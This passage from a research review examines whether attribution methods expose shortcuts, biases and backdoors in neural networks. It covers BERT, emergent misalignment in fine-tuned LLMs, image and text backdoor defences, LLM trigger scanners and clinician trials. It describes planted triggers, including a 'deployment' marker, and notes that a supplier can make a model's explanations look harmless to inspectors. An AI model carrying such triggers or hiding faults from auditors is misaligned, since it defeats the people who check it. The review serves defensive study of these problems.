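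Results for gender bias were mixed. Networks that classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses had different error rates for men and women. Disabling about 11 features lowered the measure of this bias from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. In networks trained to detect abusive language, disabling the features that workers rejected increased the bias. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, so the workers had considered them relevant. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This mostly reduced the bias but lowered F1 by 4% on the original dataset.

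The procedure is hard to scale because someone has to inspect every feature, and the standard version of BERT has 768 features in its final representation. A feature can also respond to both useful and harmful patterns.

### Fine-tuned language models and clinical notes

Recent studies look for less obvious shortcuts in larger models. *TAME* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly more generally. The training answers gave medical advice, but medical terms received only 0.44% of the attribution in the top percentile of tokens, though they made up 2.9% of all tokens. Many of the highest-scoring tokens were words such as "completely", "safe", "just" and "usually", which made the advice sound more certain than it should have.

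Masking the 40% of tokens with the highest scores made the bad behaviour 23 times rarer in a Llama model and 36 times rarer in a Qwen model. Token scores can therefore reveal a style if someone groups the words across a whole dataset. But 40% is a large share of the text, so this result is weaker evidence about the few highest-scoring words.

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) proposes comparing token scores on the same texts after each round of fine-tuning, so developers could see when a model starts to depend on a shortcut.

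For clinical notes, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, inspected a classifier's weights instead of scoring tokens. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of the notes. Phrases and class weights share the same space, so they could automatically rank phrases by how closely they matched each class. "Chest examination" was linked to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note raised the share of "no finding" notes that the classifier labelled correctly by 2.1 percentage points, and lowered the share for notes with a finding by 2.2 points. The phrase is therefore a real shortcut, but its average effect is small.

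*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers that read both an image and a text. A line beginning "Site:" raised the text's share of the attribution from 41.2% to 72.9%. An automatic check for unusual shares flagged 73.8% of the cases with a text shortcut and none of the inputs without a shortcut. Each test group had at most 15 inputs. Because the inputs without a shortcut also lacked the planted cue, the result doesn't rule out the kind of false alarm that watermarks cause in images.

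## Detecting backdoors with attribution

A backdoor is a deliberate fault, unlike the accidental ones that researchers imitated in earlier experiments by planting tags and words. Experimenters who plant a backdoor also know what attribution should find, but the test is demanding because ordinary inputs don't show the fault. In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) built a face-recognition network that gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appeared. On clean photographs it was 91.86% accurate, versus 91.84% for a network without the backdoor.

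*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also set off harmful responses in language models, so an attribution method that highlights such a word isn't necessarily wrong.

Attribution is suited to flagging incoming inputs that carry a trigger and to locating the trigger within them, because a trigger that overrides the rest of the input should receive much of the attribution score. It is much harder to tell whether a model has a backdoor before anyone has seen a triggered input, because attributions for inputs without the trigger reveal little, as with the planted tags.

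### Flagging images that carry a trigger

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, describe a defence that checks each image as it arrives:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and keep the region that scores above 15% of the maximum.
2. Compute heatmaps for other classes that parts of the image suggest, and subtract their regions. This can separate a trigger from the face beside it.
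3. Paste the suspicious region onto 100 clean images and count how many the network now assigns to the predicted class.
4. Fill the region with random noise, paste it onto the same images and record the network's average confidence.
5. Flag the original image if the two results together are unusual for a clean image.

The third step tests for reliance, and the fourth is its control. A large patch can change a prediction just by hiding the object beneath it, but if that were the cause, a patch of noise would disrupt the network too.

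Chou and colleagues tested the defence on two networks with backdoors that other researchers had built. They counted only triggered images that fooled the network.

| Network | Triggered images detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 365 of 368 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.3%) |
| Road signs | 114 of 134 (85%) | 19 of 145 (13.1%) |

They blame the weaker result for road signs on that network's coarser heatmaps, which often included parts of the sign around the trigger. A false alarm rate of 13.1% would be a serious problem in practice. If one sign in 1,000 carried a trigger, the defence would raise about 154 false alarms for each attack it caught.

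These results don't show how well an inspector could detect triggers from the heatmap alone, since Grad-CAM also highlights a region in clean images. Grad-CAM finds a candidate region, and pasting that region onto other images determines whether it is a trigger.

### Cutting the trigger out

Februus cleans every image without first deciding whether it contains a trigger, because a self-driving car can't just reject a suspicious road sign and still has to decide whether to stop. It removes the region with the highest Grad-CAM scores, and a generative network repaints the gap. The original classifier then labels the repainted image. Doan and colleagues set the size of the removed region so that accuracy on held-out images fell by less than two percentage points. They report that removing the region without repainting it can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%.

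Before cleaning, the trigger succeeded every time on all four datasets.

| Images | Attack success after cleaning | Accuracy on clean images, before | Accuracy on clean images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German road signs | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian road signs | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 points for both sets of road signs, although Doan and colleagues describe clean images as unaffected. The low attack success rate shows that the cut removed enough of the trigger to disable it. The heatmap may still have outlined the trigger imprecisely, since a cut larger than the trigger would also work.

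The defence was weaker against a trigger designed to work only on photographs of certain people. Attack success fell from 97.95% to 15.24%, and a larger cut would have lowered it further but also reduced accuracy. The model's prediction under this attack depends on both the person and the trigger, so the attribution may be split between them.

### Masking trigger words

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to text. Its defence, AttDef, first uses the language model ELECTRA to pick out texts with words that don't seem to fit. It then scores each token with a version of LRP, masks the tokens above a threshold and runs the classifier again. If the defender has the poisoned training data, AttDef also looks for words that repeatedly score highly for the same label, and masks them in every suspicious text.

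AttDef was tested on BERT classifiers with backdoors triggered by inserted words or a fixed sentence. With access to the training data, it lowered attack success by an average of 80.0 percentage points, compared with 23.4 for an earlier defence, BFClass. AttDef found more of the triggers (65% against 47%), but on average only 16% of the words it picked out of the training data were triggers, compared with 44% for BFClass. These false alarms did limited damage, because masking a harmless word seldom changes a prediction, and accuracy on clean texts fell by 2.9 points. The list of suspected words would be much less useful to an auditor who wanted to know what the trigger was.

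In the tests without the training data, the comparison was with ONION, which doesn't examine the suspect classifier. It deletes words whose removal makes the text more natural, as measured by a separate language model, GPT-2. The table gives the reduction in attack success in percentage points.

| Texts | Average length in words | ONION | AttDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 19 | 44.9 | 50.7 |
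| Tweets | 25 | 63.5 | 24.4 |
| News items | 32 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| Full film reviews | 228 | 0.1 | 51.3 |
| Average | | 44.4 | 48.3 |

AttDef's higher average comes from the full film reviews, where ONION is less effective because deleting one word barely changes how natural a long text seems. On the other three datasets, ONION's average reduction was 59 points and AttDef's was 47, so for short texts ONION's check for odd words was at least as useful as attribution.

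Each tweet contained three trigger words. When Li and colleagues inserted only one, AttDef's reduction rose from 24.4 to 60.7 points, which suggests that the attribution had been split among the triggers. They also warn that AttDef works only against fixed, inserted triggers, so a trigger that varies with the text would need a different defence.

### How accurately heatmaps recover a known trigger

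A defence can succeed with a poor heatmap, so two benchmarks scored the heatmaps directly. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven attribution methods on 36 ImageNet networks with backdoors. Half of the networks responded to a grey square, and the other half had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape. The researchers drew a box around the most highlighted part of each heatmap and calculated two scores:

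- **Overlap:** the area shared by this box and the trigger's box, divided by their combined area.
- **Recovery rate:** how often the network returns the correct label after the researchers replace everything in the highlighted box with the original pixels.

Recovery tests what the model relies on without adding unfamiliar grey patches, but it requires the image from before the attack, which a real defender doesn't have.

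The table gives overlap and recovery for some of the networks with a grey square.

| Network and trigger | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 20 × 20 pixels, corner | 0.26, 63% | 0.66, 88% | 0.56, 98% |
| VGG-16, 60 × 60 pixels, corner | 0.22, 24% | 0.28, 36% | 0.43, 60% |
| ResNet-50, 20 × 20 pixels, corner | 0.16, 100% | 0.50, 67% | 0.57, 97% |
| ResNet-50, 60 × 60 pixels, random position | 0.40, 47% | 0.55, 75% | 0.43, 69% |

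Grad-CAM's result in the third row shows why both scores are necessary. A box that contains the whole 400-pixel trigger with an overlap of 0.16 covers 400/0.16 = 2,500 pixels, about six times the trigger's area. Cutting out this box would remove the trigger, but the box is too large to show precisely where the trigger is.

LIME had the best recovery rate for 8 of the 18 networks with a grey square and 14 of the 18 with several triggers. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. It did so in some pictures, but its average overlap with the trigger was only 0.31 to 0.57 on the networks with a grey square. They also found that a few leftover trigger pixels could still cause the wrong answer, so defences like Februus may fail if they miss part of the trigger.

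Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared 16 attribution methods with a simple edge detector, a baseline that doesn't use the network. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley or a strawberry, four to a style applied to the whole image, and four to an ordinary object, such as a fork. For the patch backdoors, they measured the correlation between each method's heatmap and a map of the trigger's true position, using 100 images and two types of network, and did the same for the edge detector.

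Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten did not, even though every test image contained the trigger.

The correlation penalizes methods that produce scattered points. A 64 × 64 pixel patch covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 image. If a heatmap gives equal scores to a tenth of the patch's pixels and zero to all other pixels, its correlation with the trigger's true position is only about 0.30, even though every highlighted pixel lies on the trigger. Some methods may therefore be more useful to a person than their scores suggest. The edge detector is still an appropriate baseline, because a printed patch stands out in most photographs.

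Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that generate images to reveal a trigger, without giving them any triggered examples. In surveys of 1,000 people, participants chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and participants averaged no more than 50% correct with any single tool. None of the tools worked for the style triggers. The researchers conclude that these tools get better results than attribution with less information, but the tools were scored on multiple-choice answers and attribution on pixel correlation, which are hard to compare.

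### Judging a model from clean inputs

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) argue that a defence that needs a triggered input comes too late, because the attack has already begun. Their method, *NeuronInspect*, tries to detect a backdoor from heatmaps of clean images. For every class, not just the predicted one, it computes a gradient heatmap that keeps only positive contributions. It then measures how much the heatmap highlights in total, how scattered the highlighting is, and how much it changes from image to image. If the network has learned to respond to a trigger in one corner, the heatmap for the attacker's class may highlight that corner even when the trigger is absent.

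A weighted sum turns these properties into one score per class, and the method looks for an unusually low one:

anomaly index = |score − median score| / median distance from the median

For example, if five classes score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 4, the median is 11 and the distances from it are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 7. The median distance is 1, so the last class has an index of 7. The method flags a class when its index is above 2.

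Huang and colleagues compared this with Neural Cleanse, which searches for the trigger itself. For each class y, Neural Cleanse looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

L(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), y) + a penalty for large masks

where L is low when the network assigns the altered image to y. If an unusually small patch can send every image to one class, that class is suspect. Researchers call this approach trigger inversion. Attribution keeps the picture fixed and divides up a prediction, while inversion changes the picture until the hidden behaviour appears.

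On traffic signs, NeuronInspect identified the attacker's class in all 20 tests, which varied the trigger's pattern, position and size. Neural Cleanse identified only that class in 11 tests and missed all four of the largest triggers. NeuronInspect took 54 seconds, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse.

The evidence about false alarms is very limited. The researchers report only one clean network for each dataset. The traffic-sign network had an index of 1.34, and the handwritten-digit network had an index of 1.77, not far below the threshold. They also weighted the three properties differently on the two datasets. When they tested each property alone on traffic signs, two detected nothing, and the third flagged two wrong classes along with the right one. The main tests used small images with triggers in fixed positions, which suits a method that looks for highlighting in a constant place.

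A developer who expects a model to be inspected can also make its explanations look harmless. If the model comes from an untrusted supplier, a heatmap that shows nothing suspicious is therefore only weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

### Backdoor detection in 2025 and 2026

The main defences against backdoors now use methods other than attribution. The US intelligence research agency IARPA began a large programme on backdoors, TrojAI, in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) identify trigger inversion and statistical analysis of a model's weights as the two main detection strategies. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set. Inversion requires more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.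 Completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem.

Attribution did well in one part of the programme, on agents that had to avoid lava in a simulated world. A team calculated how small changes to inputs without a trigger would affect the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In one example, a sound agent's attributions contained negative scores that discouraged it from entering the lava, while those of an agent with a backdoor contained none. A classifier trained on such scores distinguished agents with backdoors from sound ones with an AUC of 99%, and 98% in new environments without further tuning. This is better evidence than NeuronInspect's that clean inputs can reveal a backdoor. But the classifier had learned from agents already labelled as sound or faulty, as had the judge in the earlier experiment with planted squares and stripes.

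TrojAI also found that models can acquire "natural trojans" without an attacker. These are ordinary shortcuts, such as a link between cows and grass. Finding one is a false alarm for someone looking for an attacker, but a success for someone debugging the model.

Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible text triggers. Later work has made some progress. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that reconstructs triggers without knowing them or the attacker's goal in advance. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The false alarm rate is still uncertain because so few clean models were tested. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still pass all 13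 about a quarter of the time.

Another method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), finds phrases close to the trigger. For a model that responds to a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor could use such phrases as a starting point for further tests.

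Attribution can then help explain another method's alarm. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a detector that reads a model's internal activations caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs, with false alarms on 9.93% of clean ones. Input attribution then ranked the trigger word first in 94.0% of cases. For a second model, attribution combined with an analysis of internal activations ranked it first in 499 of 500 cases. *Z-PEFT* (2026) applies SHAP to the detector instead of the suspect model. The SHAP scores show which properties of the suspect model's weights led to the verdict, but not which input would set off the backdoor.

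*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a trigger can be ordinary context, such as the current year in a model's instructions. Even if attribution correctly ranked the year first, the ranking might not look suspicious, and an auditor would still need a reliance test to learn that the year was a trigger.

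## Experiments on whether people find the fault

Most backdoor defences process attribution scores automatically, but a developer or doctor who checks a model has to interpret a heatmap. A heatmap that highlights the right spot helps only if that person recognises the fault. User studies can show whether this happens, unlike measures such as the K-SSD.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

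The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same images with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or background.

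| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned the snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the students also saw the images a second time, after questions that gave them a reason to look for a pattern. A control group that saw the images twice without explanations would have separated these effects. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the study also had no control with uninformative explanations, which would have shown whether people pay more attention just because an image comes with a heatmap.

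The study also didn't include a classifier without a fault, so it can't measure false alarms. A student who distrusted every classifier would have given the right answer. Before seeing the explanations, 17 of the 27 students did not trust this one, and its two mistakes made the fault almost obvious.

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did include a better classifier for comparison. Crowd workers were shown the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers and a version trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words, and chose which would do better in the real world. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%), so test accuracy would have favoured it, but it was less accurate on web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers saw up to six posts with up to six highlighted words each. There were 100 workers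 for each combination of explanation method and post-selection method, and most chose correctly with every combination.

The workers did best when software chose posts that together covered the most important words. If Wᵢⱼ is the LIME score of word j in post i, the importance of a word and the value of a set of posts V are

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), c(V) = sum of Iⱼ over the words that appear in at least one explanation in V

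The software keeps adding the post that raises c(V) the most. A header word such as "Posting" affects many predictions, so it has high importance and is likely to be included. This addresses part of the unknown-signal problem, because nobody has to know in advance which posts contain the shortcut.

Crowd workers could also repair the original classifier by marking words to delete. Its accuracy on the web pages rose after three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total. When the software selected the posts, workers deleted about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers chose 174 of these words. The workers knew nothing about machine learning but could see that names and headers had nothing to do with religion.

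### Rating faulty dog classifiers

In their 2020 study of planted bugs, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows median ratings.

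| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels and the network with a reset top layer, mostly because of their predictions. They also rejected a network that had to classify breeds it had never seen in training.

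For the model that relied on the background, most participants said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The heatmaps therefore influenced them, but some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. That seems too harsh for the gradient and SmoothGrad, where ratings fell from 4 for the sound model to 2 for the one that relied on the background, but it fits Integrated Gradients, where both models got 3. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the heatmaps lowered the ratings.

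Adebayo and colleagues added such a group in a 2022 study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale, using SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV's concept scores, the training images ranked highest by influence functions, or only the predictions.

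| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who received no warning, those who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, the same as the sound model. Those who saw SmoothGrad explanations gave it a median of 3, a statistically significant difference. The researchers count this as a failure because 3 is the middle of the scale and participants did not conclusively reject the model. A 3 could still be useful if it leads an unsure tester to run a reliance test, which would catch the fault, but it is useless if the company sells every model that nobody rejects.

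The warning did not lower the faulty model's median rating among participants who saw SmoothGrad. Only the warned TCAV group rated that model 2. This may be because TCAV scores named concepts, so someone who has heard about a suspicious tag can look up its score, while someone with a heatmap must judge how much highlighting is too much. But the TCAV group's rating of the sound model also fell with the warning, from 4 to 3, so general suspicion probably caused part of the faulty model's drop. Among participants given no explanations, the warning lowered the sound model's rating and left the faulty model's at 4.

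### Predicting what a biased model will do

Colin and colleagues avoided questions about trust. They tested whether people could learn a model's rule well enough to predict its answers on new images. Each of their 1,150 participants, recruited online, saw five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven others. They did this three times. Some participants saw heatmaps with the five learning images, but nobody saw one during the test, so a heatmap couldn't give the answer away. Separate participants tried each kind of heatmap, which removes the effect of a second look. The measure was

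utility = accuracy after learning with heatmaps / accuracy after learning without them

averaged over different numbers of learning images. A value of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

One task was a version of the husky and wolf test. Another used the leaves of two plant families, which laypeople can't easily tell apart, and the third used two kinds of fox that a standard ImageNet network often confused. As a control, some participants saw maps, computed without the model, of what naturally catches the eye in a picture.

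| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For huskies and wolves, participants did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no heatmap. In the last round, those who had learned with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had learned without heatmaps. The model got half of the images wrong, so people who just named the animal would have scored about 50%. This is better evidence than the original husky test that heatmaps can teach people about a model's shortcut. The control maps did not help, so the benefit came from information about the model.

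None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps for the foxes were less faithful to the model or more complicated, but neither explained the failure. Heatmaps tended to be less useful when the highlighted areas looked similar in the two classes. If the heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a viewer still can't tell whether the network responds to their width, tip or colour. But snow and grass look so different that the highlighted location is almost a complete explanation.

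Someone can predict a model's answers without finding its fault. They could learn that snow means "wolf" and never ask whether that is a good rule, although few people would approve of it once they had noticed it. A bigger problem is that the test doesn't measure how well people would do with a model whose shortcut affects only a few images, because here the background mattered throughout and the 15 learning images included many mistakes.

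Other studies have found less benefit. According to the 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, Alqaraawi and others (2020) found that LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its answers on new images. The same paper cites Chu and others (2020) among studies that cast doubt on whether attributions help people debug wrong predictions. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial images in which participants had to identify the features that biased a model. Neither counterfactual images nor concept-based explanations helped more than no explanation. The experiment didn't include attribution, but it suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to heatmaps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2018) found that people had trouble spotting the mistakes of a linear model of house prices even when they were shown its coefficients.

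### A trial with biased diagnostic models

The largest test with clinicians is a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

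The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The biases were tied to patient characteristics that a chest X-ray reveals. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a model biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, with an explanation that highlighted body fat. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions explanations that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. In these examples, the heatmap highlighted the feature behind the bias, so the trial mainly tests how clinicians respond to a heatmap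 that shows the fault.

| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

If the explanations had exposed the bias, clinicians could have ignored the model and returned to about 73%, but they remained 9.1 points below that. The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. They also came with a gain of 1.5 points when the model was sound. Since the gains were similarly small in both cases, there is no sign that clinicians used the heatmaps specifically as a warning.

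Diagnostic accuracy doesn't show whether the clinicians noticed anything odd. A doctor might see the highlighted fat, remember that heart failure is more common in overweight people, and accept the prediction as reasonable. Another might find the heatmap strange but assume the model had detected something real. Asking the clinicians afterwards what they thought the model was using, as Ribeiro and colleagues asked their students, would help distinguish these cases. The distinction matters because the first doctor needs to know more about how a bias can arise, while the second needs permission to overrule the software.

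### Later trials with clinicians

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and clinicians found the explanations useful in 20 of 22. But more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and just six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Rezaeian, Bergomi, Natali and Gallée were each first author of one of these six studies, and Cabitza was first author of two.

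| Study | Clinicians | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaeian, 2025 | 28 | Maps of the tumour's location | More detail lowered accuracy |
| Bergomi, 2025 | 10 | Several, including SHAP | 86% compliance with the AI |
| Natali, 2023 | 16 | Coloured heatmaps | No improvement in accuracy |
| Gallée, 2024 | 6 | Attributes and typical examples | More confidence in right and wrong predictions |
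| Cabitza, 2024 | 16 | Similar earlier cases | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| Cabitza, 2025 | 10 | Evidence for and against a diagnosis | Better accuracy and better-placed trust |

The 86% compliance rate is the most alarming number in the table, because Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians followed the model even when its predictions were deliberately wrong. Bergomi and colleagues' *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* surveyed five infectious-disease and five emergency specialists at one Italian hospital about which patients need hospitalisation. The figure doesn't show how often they would have followed the same predictions without explanations, so it is evidence of overreliance but not evidence that SHAP caused it.

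Both positive results come from Cabitza's designs, which make clinicians compare alternatives. Showing a doctor the evidence against a diagnosis may work better than highlighting the evidence for it, but these studies, with 10 and 16 participants, are too small to establish that. Neither tested a model with a planted shortcut, which is a different problem from an ordinary error on one patient because a shortcut can make the model wrong about a whole group, such as every overweight patient.

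Larger studies of heatmaps are mostly consistent with the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and others (2023), 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so an inaccurate attribution method can't explain the result. Jin and others (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made because of the heatmaps were wrong.

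Explanations in tables don't seem to have much more influence. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions, but also showing the importance of each feature did not increase the effect. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced them, so the favourable opinions in the 2026 review may be weak evidence about behaviour.

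### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways, so we can't say exactly how much each difference matters. Whether people can see the model's mistakes probably matters a lot. The students saw the husky and wolf classifier get two of ten pictures wrong, and the model misclassified half of Colin's husky and wolf images. The participants who rejected the dog classifiers most firmly did so because of the classifiers' predictions. A shortcut that still works on the test images doesn't cause such mistakes, and this is when an auditor needs the heatmap. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial did see wrong predictions, but they could recognise them only by making the correct diagnosis themselves.

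People's tasks also affect what they look for. A quality tester has to judge the model, while a doctor has to diagnose the patient and may only glance at the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. A doctor who sees one patient at a time also has little chance to notice that the model highlights fat in every overweight patient. Software that showed those patients' heatmaps side by side would make the pattern easier to see, but none of these trials tested that.

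Warning people beforehand makes less difference than expected to whether they find the fault. Only one of these studies randomly varied the warning, and the warning did not change the median rating of the faulty model with SmoothGrad. The students in the husky and wolf study identified the snow without a warning, although being asked how the classifier worked may have served as one.

Snow was also unusually easy to recognize as a spurious cue. It covered a large area away from the animal, and anyone can see that it doesn't determine whether the animal is a dog or a wolf. Bone and fat belong in a chest X-ray, so highlights on them look less suspicious, as do highlights on the drains and pacemakers in earlier cases.

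To spot a fault, people need to know the subject and understand that models can learn spurious correlations. Few participants had both kinds of knowledge, though Ribeiro and colleagues chose students who understood spurious correlations and tested them on a subject everybody knows. Clinicians can tell that bone density is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, but may not realise that a model can learn such a rule and still score well. An engineer may realise this but not know that the rule is medically unsound.

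Less experienced doctors seem to gain the most from advice that comes with an explanation, but they may also be the most vulnerable when that advice is wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that its system made junior clinicians significantly more accurate at choosing insulin doses but hardly changed the accuracy of senior ones. Both groups became more confident.

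The way this system produces explanations could hide a model's faults from an auditor. It looks for scores that reproduce the dosing model's output, but penalises scores that conflict with medical rules. A panel of three experts helped to refine those rules until the explanations matched medical common sense. Suppose a faulty model lowers the dose by 2 units when blood sugar is high, but the rules don't allow high blood sugar to count towards a lower dose. A strong enough penalty would remove the negative score and shift the 2 units to other features, so the explanation would look sensible because the evidence of the fault had been removed. He and colleagues measure success partly by how well the explanations agree with experts, so hiding the fault would improve the result on that measure.

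## How practitioners use attribution tools for debugging

Developers at work decide for themselves whether to compute attributions, which method to trust and when to stop checking, whereas in user experiments researchers choose the model, the explanation and the question. Most of the evidence about developers' decisions comes from interviews and surveys published between 2019 and 2023, so their habits may have changed since.

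### Who uses attribution, and for what

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to find out why their models did badly on certain inputs. The others described how their organisations used explanations. Attribution was the most common technique, usually with Shapley values. The main users were engineers checking a model before deployment, not the people affected by its decisions. Many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so the sample may overrepresent users of explanations.

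One company trained a model on videos of drivers to detect raised cheeks. The heatmaps highlighted the mouth instead of the cheeks, probably because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers found heatmaps useful on tiny datasets but could not combine them across 100 million video frames. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that simple gradient-based methods can detect spurious correlations. That is plausible for the cheek detector, but they report no test of whether it relied on the mouth, and no one can tell from an interview how many faults the engineers missed.

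### Built-in faults in a table of incomes

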